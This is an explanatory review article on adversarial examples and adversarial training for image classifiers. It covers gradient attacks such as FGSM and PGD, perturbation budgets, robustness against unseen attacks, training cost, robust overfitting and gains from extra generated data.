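# Adversarial training against gradient attacks: robustness gained, weakness to unseen attacks and the cost in clean accuracy

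## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is the main practical defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify them. The training program alters inputs to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered inputs. The defence works best against the kind of alteration used in training. It can fail badly against other kinds, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Nearly all the evidence consists of accuracy figures, mostly for image classifiers. These figures mean little unless the reader knows how the attacker searched for alterations and how large the alterations could be.

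Adversarial examples predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates their use against spam filters to 2004. It credits Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups with independently discovering in 2013 that an attacker can compute such examples from a model's gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record and too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

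### Loss, gradient and the size of a change

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, usually pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one. The *loss*, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model is on input x when the correct label is y and the model's parameters are θ. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

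Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input x. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each pixel value in x. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A *gradient attack* uses these rates to choose how to alter the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also computes this one, so the attack takes little computation.

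The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the picture. Researchers call the alterations that an attacker may make the *perturbation set*, and they usually define it by a size limit, the budget ε. Three measures of size are common. Take an input of three numbers and the alteration (0.3, −0.4, 0):

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.4.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
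- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.7.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value slightly, while an ℓ1 budget of a suitable size lets the attacker change a few values drastically.

### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies three inputs by the weights (1, −2, 0.5), adds the results, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the answer is yes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each input with a positive weight and adds 0.2 to the input with a negative weight. The altered input (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) has a score of 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the answer becomes no. The score has fallen by 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.7, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.

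Even here, the choice of norm affects how far an attack can lower the score. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the best attack lowers it by 0.2 times the Euclidean length of the weights, or about 0.46, which does not flip the answer. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.2, the best attack changes only the second input and lowers the score by 0.4, which also leaves the answer unchanged.

With three inputs, the attacker needs a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the damage grows with the number of inputs, even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by ε × m × n. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so if m is 0.1 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.03), the score moves by 9.6. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear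 model (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly around any input. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's behaviour changes along a line leading away from an input, and found more changes in the direction of the attack than in random directions. So although the linear example is a good guide to how a gradient attack works, it is a doubtful explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable to one.

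### Two gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear recipe into the *fast gradient sign method*, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered input, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear model above, this is the alteration already worked out, and no other alteration within the budget raises the loss more. For a deep network, it is a guess at the worst alteration, because the gradient at x may not show how the loss changes farther from x.

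*Projected gradient descent*, PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the projection Π returns the input to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this limits the change in each coordinate to at most ε from its original value. In the linear example with α = 0.1, each coordinate's change reaches the budget of 0.2 after two steps. A third step would increase it to 0.3, and the projection brings it back to 0.2. PGD gains nothing over FGSM in this example because the gradient is constant, but on a deep network the gradient changes between steps, so the extra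 steps make the attack stronger.

Mądry and colleagues started each PGD run from a random point inside the perturbation set. When they did 100,000 runs on a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the standard reference for ℓ∞ robustness.

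### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines *robust accuracy* strictly, as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute this share for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time as networks grow.

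Researchers instead report accuracy after a particular attack with a particular budget. This is an upper bound on the true figure, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. The overestimate can be large. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD with the same budget. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and so does gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, therefore tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

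### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. A *gradient-free* attack uses only the target's outputs, which may be confidence scores or, in the hardest case, only the predicted label. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers who can only query the model, while the 2026 paper on prototype classifiers uses it for transfer attacks.

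Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker knows less about the model. The same CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD used its own gradients, and 64.2% when the attack used those of an independently trained copy. Attackers without gradients can estimate them by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and observing the output. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that estimating a single gradient this way takes 120,001 queries for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels. More efficient methods typically need under 1,000 queries for a whole attack, according to NIST.

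White-box testing is nevertheless the norm. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that the scenario is realistic, because an attacker who could read a system's parameters and edit its pixels could simply change the prediction. This is a fair objection to using white-box results to predict real attacks, but it has less force when they are used to test the worst case. A deliberate search can find faults that random testing would probably miss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

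### The datasets and their usual budgets

Four image collections supply most of the evidence.

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in grey, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and the same budgets.
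- ImageNet, in its common form, has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but digits stay legible under heavy grey noise because each pixel is close to either black or white. At 0.5 the task becomes impossible, because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Budgets for ℓ1 are less standardized. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used 2000/255, about 7.8, in one set of CIFAR-10 comparisons, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only when the norm and budget are the same.

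Croce and colleagues use limits small enough that the true label should not change, and they call robustness within those limits necessary but not sufficient. For images, the limits bear some relation to what people can see, but *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely examined whether the same limits make sense for tabular data or security records.

### Five ways for an attack to be unseen

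Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and it leaves the true label unchanged. This definition covers at least five situations, and a model that is robust in one may fail in another. Suppose a defender has trained a CIFAR-10 model against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The smallest departure is *a new search method inside the same perturbation set*. The attacker still changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, but searches for the damaging change differently, for example with another loss function or without gradients. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the search alone can matter. In one experiment, attackers could rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels. The target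 was a standard model, trained without adversarial examples, with a clean accuracy of 92.6%. With the same changes allowed each time, its accuracy fell to 62.7% under a 200-step gradient-based search, 20.1% under the worst of ten random tries, and 2.8% under a search through a grid of 775 combinations. Gradients are a much better guide for pixel changes limited by a norm, but a new search may still find damaging changes that the old one missed.

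An attacker may also keep the same norm and method but use a *larger budget*, such as 16/255. The MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above that value. Testing at small budgets can also make a model look more robust than it is. Kang and colleagues found that an ImageNet model trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping, which stretches and bends the image, until they increased the amount of warping.

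Switching to another norm changes the shape of the perturbation set as well as its size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Using that whole ℓ2 budget on a single value changes it by about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Neither set contains the other, so training on one leaves part of the other uncovered. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) warn in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a defence built for one type of perturbation offers no guarantee against other types and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them.

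Some changes to an image do not fit any norm well. Shifting a row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) by one place, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives (1, 0, 1, 0). A person sees the same stripes, yet every value has changed by the maximum amount. Rotation and warping have the same effect wherever an image has sharp edges. Limits on such changes use their own units, such as degrees or pixels of displacement. Kang and colleagues added attacks that lay fog, snow or patterned noise over a picture and tune it to raise the model's error. Random versions of these attacks barely affected classifiers, and light tuned snow did more harm than heavy random snow.

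Finally, an attacker can *combine several kinds of change*, such as a small rotation followed by an ℓ∞ change. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy from this pair is roughly the sum of the losses from each alone. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks that blend two types of change in varying proportions, and these lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models even further. A model can therefore do well when each kind of change is tested separately and still fail when an attacker mixes them.

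The five cases do not count equally against a defence. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack "breaks" a defence only if it stays within the limits that the defender stated. By that rule, only a new search method, of the five, can refute a claim of robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Success with a larger budget, another norm, a rotation or a mixture does not refute the claim, but it shows that the claim may be worth little to someone whose attackers do not keep to those limits.

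## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a *min-max objective*, which most later work has kept:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the alteration, S is the perturbation set, and E is the average over inputs x with their labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration in S that raises the loss most while the parameters θ stay fixed. The outer minimization adjusts θ to minimize the average of that highest loss.

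If the highest loss on an input is below 0.69, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half under every alteration in S, so no allowed attack can change the prediction. This guarantee holds however the attacker searches, because the maximum covers every alteration in S. But training can only estimate this maximum, and much of the theory and evidence below concerns how good the estimate is.

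### Where the idea came from

Szegedy's group had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but finding each example took an expensive optimization. FGSM made the examples cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gave equal weight to the clean input and its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" recomputed the altered inputs against the current parameters throughout training, so the model could not memorize a fixed set of them. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25, this cut a network's error rate on fast gradient sign method (FGSM) examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples.

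Goodfellow and colleagues described their procedure as minimizing the worst-case error. It does so exactly for a linear model but only approximately for a deep network.

The min-max form comes from *robust optimization*, the study of decisions that remain good when the data may lie anywhere within a stated "uncertainty set". Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) applied the idea to neural networks. Both groups considered the inner problem too hard to solve exactly and replaced it with a single step based on a linear approximation.

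Testing with a single-step attack then hid how much the approximation missed. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.7, which no classifier can really achieve because the task is already impossible at 0.5.

Mądry and colleagues kept the same objective but solved the inner problem more thoroughly, replacing the single step with many-step PGD. They also trained only on the altered inputs, dropping the half of the earlier loss computed on clean inputs. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting method as the standard way to do adversarial training in practice.

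### One training step

Training goes through the data in minibatches, small groups of images that each produce one update of the parameters. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the program does the following for each minibatch:

1. Take the images x and their correct labels y.
2. Add to each pixel value a random number between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered images, using the current parameters, and move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
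4. Bring any pixel value that is now more than 8/255 from its original back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the images have taken seven gradient steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images, this time with respect to the parameters, and change the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
7. Discard the altered images and take the next minibatch.

Seven steps of 2/255 add up to 14/255, so if the gradient keeps its sign, seven-eighths of the random starting values can reach the edge of the allowed range. The program runs PGD once per image in each pass through the data, with a new random start each time, whereas a careful attacker would restart it several times on the same image.

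The linear model from the previous section illustrates step 6. Its weights were (1, −2, 0.5), and the worst alteration turned the input (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), lowering the score from 0.5 to −0.2. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), and a learning rate of 1, one update on the altered input changes the weights to about (1.16, −1.84, 0.61). The clean score rises to 0.64 and the worst-case score to −0.08.

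An ordinary update on the unaltered input would have raised the clean score slightly more, to 0.66, and the worst-case score slightly less, to −0.10. The difference comes mainly from the second weight, which is the largest and so the most useful to the attacker. The attack raised the second input from 0.1 to 0.3, so the adversarial update shrinks that weight about four times as much as the ordinary update does.

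### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst alteration may change when the parameters do. *Danskin's theorem*, a 1960s result in optimization, gives conditions under which the update can ignore this dependence.

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any alteration in S can cause on one input. The theorem requires that S be closed and bounded, that the loss be differentiable in θ for every alteration, and that this gradient vary continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one alteration δ* then gives the highest loss,

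∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary training gradient at the worst input. The worst alteration δ changes with θ, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because at a maximum, a small shift in δ either leaves the loss unchanged to first order or would take δ outside S.

We can check this with the toy loss θδ − δ²/2, where θ and δ are both between −1 and 1. For a given θ, the loss is largest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2, and the derivative of that maximum with respect to θ is θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ, with δ held fixed at its best value, gives δ, which is also θ.

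#### Several worst alterations

When several alterations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss φ, whatever the learning rate. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. It contradicts a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which stated that a step against the gradient at any of the tied alterations would lower φ.

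When two alterations of an input tie for the highest loss, a training step based on only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small downhill step of η times the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered both.

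Exact ties should be rare. Huang and colleagues showed that the formula holds at almost every setting of the parameters, provided φ never changes faster than some fixed rate. But training may move the parameters towards ties, because lowering the highest loss tends to bring it level with the next highest.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update that takes several of the worst alterations into account. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, two very common components. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

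#### Assumptions that fail for neural networks

Typical networks also break the theorem's conditions because their loss is not continuously differentiable. ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, create kinks in it. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never encounter one.

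A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, and higher ones may exist elsewhere in S. Mądry and colleagues answer that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region where that maximum is the highest. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the argument doesn't cover the rest of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a poor solution to the inner maximization can give a gradient of zero, which stalls training while the model is still vulnerable.

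Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that when the outer minimization is not convex and the inner maximization is not concave, as is the case for neural networks, any method using only function values and gradients can need exponentially many queries to find even an approximate stationary point, where neither side can gain much by a small move. Plain minimization has no such barrier. The proof relies on specially constructed functions, so it does not show that training a real network is this hard. The result implies that the success of adversarial training must depend on something particular to networks and their data, and the evidence for that success is experimental.

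### Evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough

The main evidence is the restart experiment from the previous section, in which Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times per image. They used five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and tested both a standard network and an adversarially trained one on each image. The final losses clustered tightly in every case and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

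The runs had found different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the set and lay in directions nearly at right angles from the original image. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So these images seem to have a great many worst alterations, all about equally bad. If that holds generally, it matters little which peak PGD reaches, and training can rely on a single run per image.

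The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training, as one would expect if the updates were valid in practice despite the gaps in the theory.

Still, ten images are few, and the runs all used the same method, so they could all miss the same peak. If PGD could reach a much higher peak only from starting points in one ten-millionth of the perturbation set, 100,000 random starts would have a 99% chance of missing it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, and argue only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

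This is the basis of their *first-order conjecture* that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies only on gradients of the loss. They compare this protection to that of modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. Their trained networks kept much of their accuracy under the other attacks they tried, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

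The conjecture applies only to changes inside the perturbation set. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the training objective does not include an image with a single pixel value changed by 9/255 or an image rotated by ten degrees, so even a perfect solution of the min-max problem would not determine the model's behaviour on those inputs. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that search without gradients, although Mądry and colleagues expected attackers with less access to the network to do worse.

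### Why the network must be large

Solving the min-max problem is useful only if the solution has a low loss, which depends on what the network can represent. A robust classifier must give the same label to every image within the ℓ∞ budget of a point, so it has to separate the boxes around the points, while an ordinary classifier only has to separate the points themselves. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through many of the boxes.

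Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks could classify the digits after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3, they predicted the same class for every image.

The training objective explains the collapse. If a network assigns each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth regardless of the image, no attack can change its output, and its loss is always ln 10, or 2.30. A network too small to achieve a lower worst-case loss therefore minimizes the objective by producing this constant output, which gives it a clean accuracy of about 10%.

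The worst-case loss fell as model capacity increased. On CIFAR-10, making a residual network's layers ten times wider mostly improved the PGD-trained model's clean accuracy, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 43.7% to 45.8%. The gap in clean accuracy between the PGD-trained model and a standard model of the same size narrowed from 13 points to 8.

### What it costs in compute

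Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update. Training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or eight times with seven steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model takes about four days to train on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, earlier groups had used 53 and 128 processors. Extra hardware can shorten training only to a limited extent, because each PGD step starts from the result of the previous one.

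Shafahi and colleagues made adversarial training faster by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image, then updating both at once. Their program trains on each minibatch several times in a row so that the alteration to the image can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 this took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8%, and clean accuracy was about one point lower.

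Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single gradient step and added a random start. An epoch (one pass through the training data) then takes about as much computation as two standard epochs. They reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, while earlier papers had reported 80 hours for PGD training.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the single step, because Wong and colleagues also used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, both of which help any form of training. When they applied these to PGD training, it took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while their best single-step model took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%. The single step itself therefore made training between five and six times faster but lowered robust accuracy by more than four percentage points. Single-step training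 also risks what Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Much of the later work tries to avoid the collapse while keeping computation low. In *SORA*, for instance, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) adjust the step size to how sharply the loss curves, using gradients already computed during training. Other methods save computation within multi-step training. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD soon after the model misclassifies the image. YOPO, as reviewed in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), avoids most full backward passes with an approximation based on the network's first layer.

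*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods on the same network, with the same training schedule and no extra data. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final model. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods with added safeguards against collapse.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
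|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| "Free" training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| Single step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| Single step, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds against PGD without weight averaging. But they applied weight averaging to the single-step methods too, so PGD with weight averaging (the first row) is the fairer comparison. Compared with it, NuAT and LIET are at most half a point lower in robust accuracy and about one and a half points lower in clean accuracy, and they take around 40% of the time. Simpler single-step training remains unreliable. With a random start, its robust accuracy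 had a standard deviation of more than five points across the three runs.

Adversarial training can also work without gradients with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a method that takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Training with forty steps takes 8.7 times as much computation as this method, while training with a single step takes less. Memory is also an obstacle for large transformers, so some groups now freeze most of a pretrained model's parameters and adversarially train only small added modules.

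## Training experiments: robustness to the attack used in training

Adversarial training should at least protect a network against the kind of attack used in training, with the same norm and budget and a similar search method. The experiments in this section test this protection on images the network has never seen. Since 2017, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 45% to about 75%. Much of the gain came from more training data, and robust accuracy is still far below clean accuracy.

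### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST against forty steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3. After ordinary training, the same network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. After adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 93.2% under forty steps of PGD and 89.3% under the strongest test, a hundred steps with twenty random starts per digit.

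With forty steps, going from one random start to twenty lowered the network's accuracy under attack by almost three points. This is more than one might expect, given how tightly the final losses clustered in the restart experiment. Presumably the loss on the additional misclassified digits had ended close to the value where the prediction flips, so a slightly higher peak was enough to flip it.

The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training.

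They also varied the attack's budget without retraining the networks. At budgets up to the one used in training, both networks did at least as well as at the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy fell abruptly just above 0.3, possibly because nearly every pixel in its images is close to black or white. On such images, though not on photographs, a network can erase all changes within the budget by ignoring any grey level below a cutoff slightly above 0.3. Changes larger than the cutoff would still get through.

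### Robustness on training images and on new ones

The low CIFAR-10 figure is mostly a failure to generalize. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network could learn to classify nearly all attacked training images correctly and still fail on about half of the attacked test images. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was similar for training and test images. They suspected that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, and proved this for a simple model of the data.

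A numerical example of their model shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose one class has a fixed pattern of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Each input is its class pattern plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate. The learner does not know the pattern, so it reverses the signs of the second class's training examples, averages them with those of the first class, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

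A single training example is enough to classify more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly. The weights are very noisy, but their errors mostly cancel over 10,000 coordinates. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example earlier. The errors do not cancel in this sum, because an error in either direction usually increases it. Accuracy under attack is therefore practically zero with one training example. It is still under 10% with three examples, and above 99% with ten.

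The number of examples needed for robustness in this model grows with ε²√d, where d is the number of coordinates, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. The formula cannot be used to calculate how many examples CIFAR-10 needs, because photographs are not patterns plus Gaussian noise. It does show that a shortage of data alone can cause a large gap between clean and robust accuracy, even when a good robust solution exists.

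#### Robust overfitting

Longer training widens the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tracked both through whole training runs. Robust accuracy kept rising on the training images, but on the test images it peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined for the rest of the run. They named this *robust overfitting*. It surprised people because in ordinary deep learning, training long after the model fits the data usually does little harm to test accuracy.

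The remedy is to stop training at the peak, which can be found by attacking a few held-out images after each pass through the data. Stopping early improved robustness as much as the better-known algorithmic changes of the time. On RobustBench, the PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues scores 53.4% under AutoAttack, and an early network trained with TRADES scores 53.1%. TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training whose loss adds the error on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%. Some of the nine-point difference between it and the network of Rice and colleagues may come from size, since the latter was twice as wide.

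Weight averaging also reduces the decline in robustness late in training, which probably explains part of the six points it added to PGD training in Pan and Yao's comparison. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a related method that blends the parameters from successive stages of training. With a ResNet-18 on three datasets, the final version of the network was almost as robust as the best one. AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than with the best competing method, so preventing the late decline does not add much to peak robustness.

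### More data, real and generated

If a shortage of examples limits robustness, more examples should help, even without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that ordinary classification needs few labelled examples, so an ordinary classifier can label the rest. In the numerical model above, the one-example classifier could label nine more inputs almost without error, and a learner could then average all ten. Carmon and colleagues proved that this approach works in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, they took half a million unlabelled photographs from a larger collection, labelled them with a standard model, and trained adversarially on these and the original images. The resulting network scores 59.5% on RobustBench, about six points above the TRADES network trained on only the original 50,000 images.

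Later groups replaced the photographs with pictures from generative models. The table lists RobustBench entries that all use the same network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. The first four come from a DeepMind group around Sven Gowal and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, and the last comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

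| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.3% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy, which few other changes to the method do. It can also make up for a smaller network. A PreActResNet-18, many times smaller than the WideResNet in the table, reached 58.6% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images, more than the WideResNet reached without any. The quality of the images seems to matter at least as much as their number, since the 50 million images from 2023 helped more than the 100 million from 2021. But the rows also differ in other training details, so the table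 doesn't show how much of each gain is due to the data.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps and changed only the share of generated images in each batch. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD. These figures rose to 88.9% and 62.6% when a tenth of the images were generated, and to 94.4% and 73.8% at nine-tenths. Going from nine-tenths to all generated images lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

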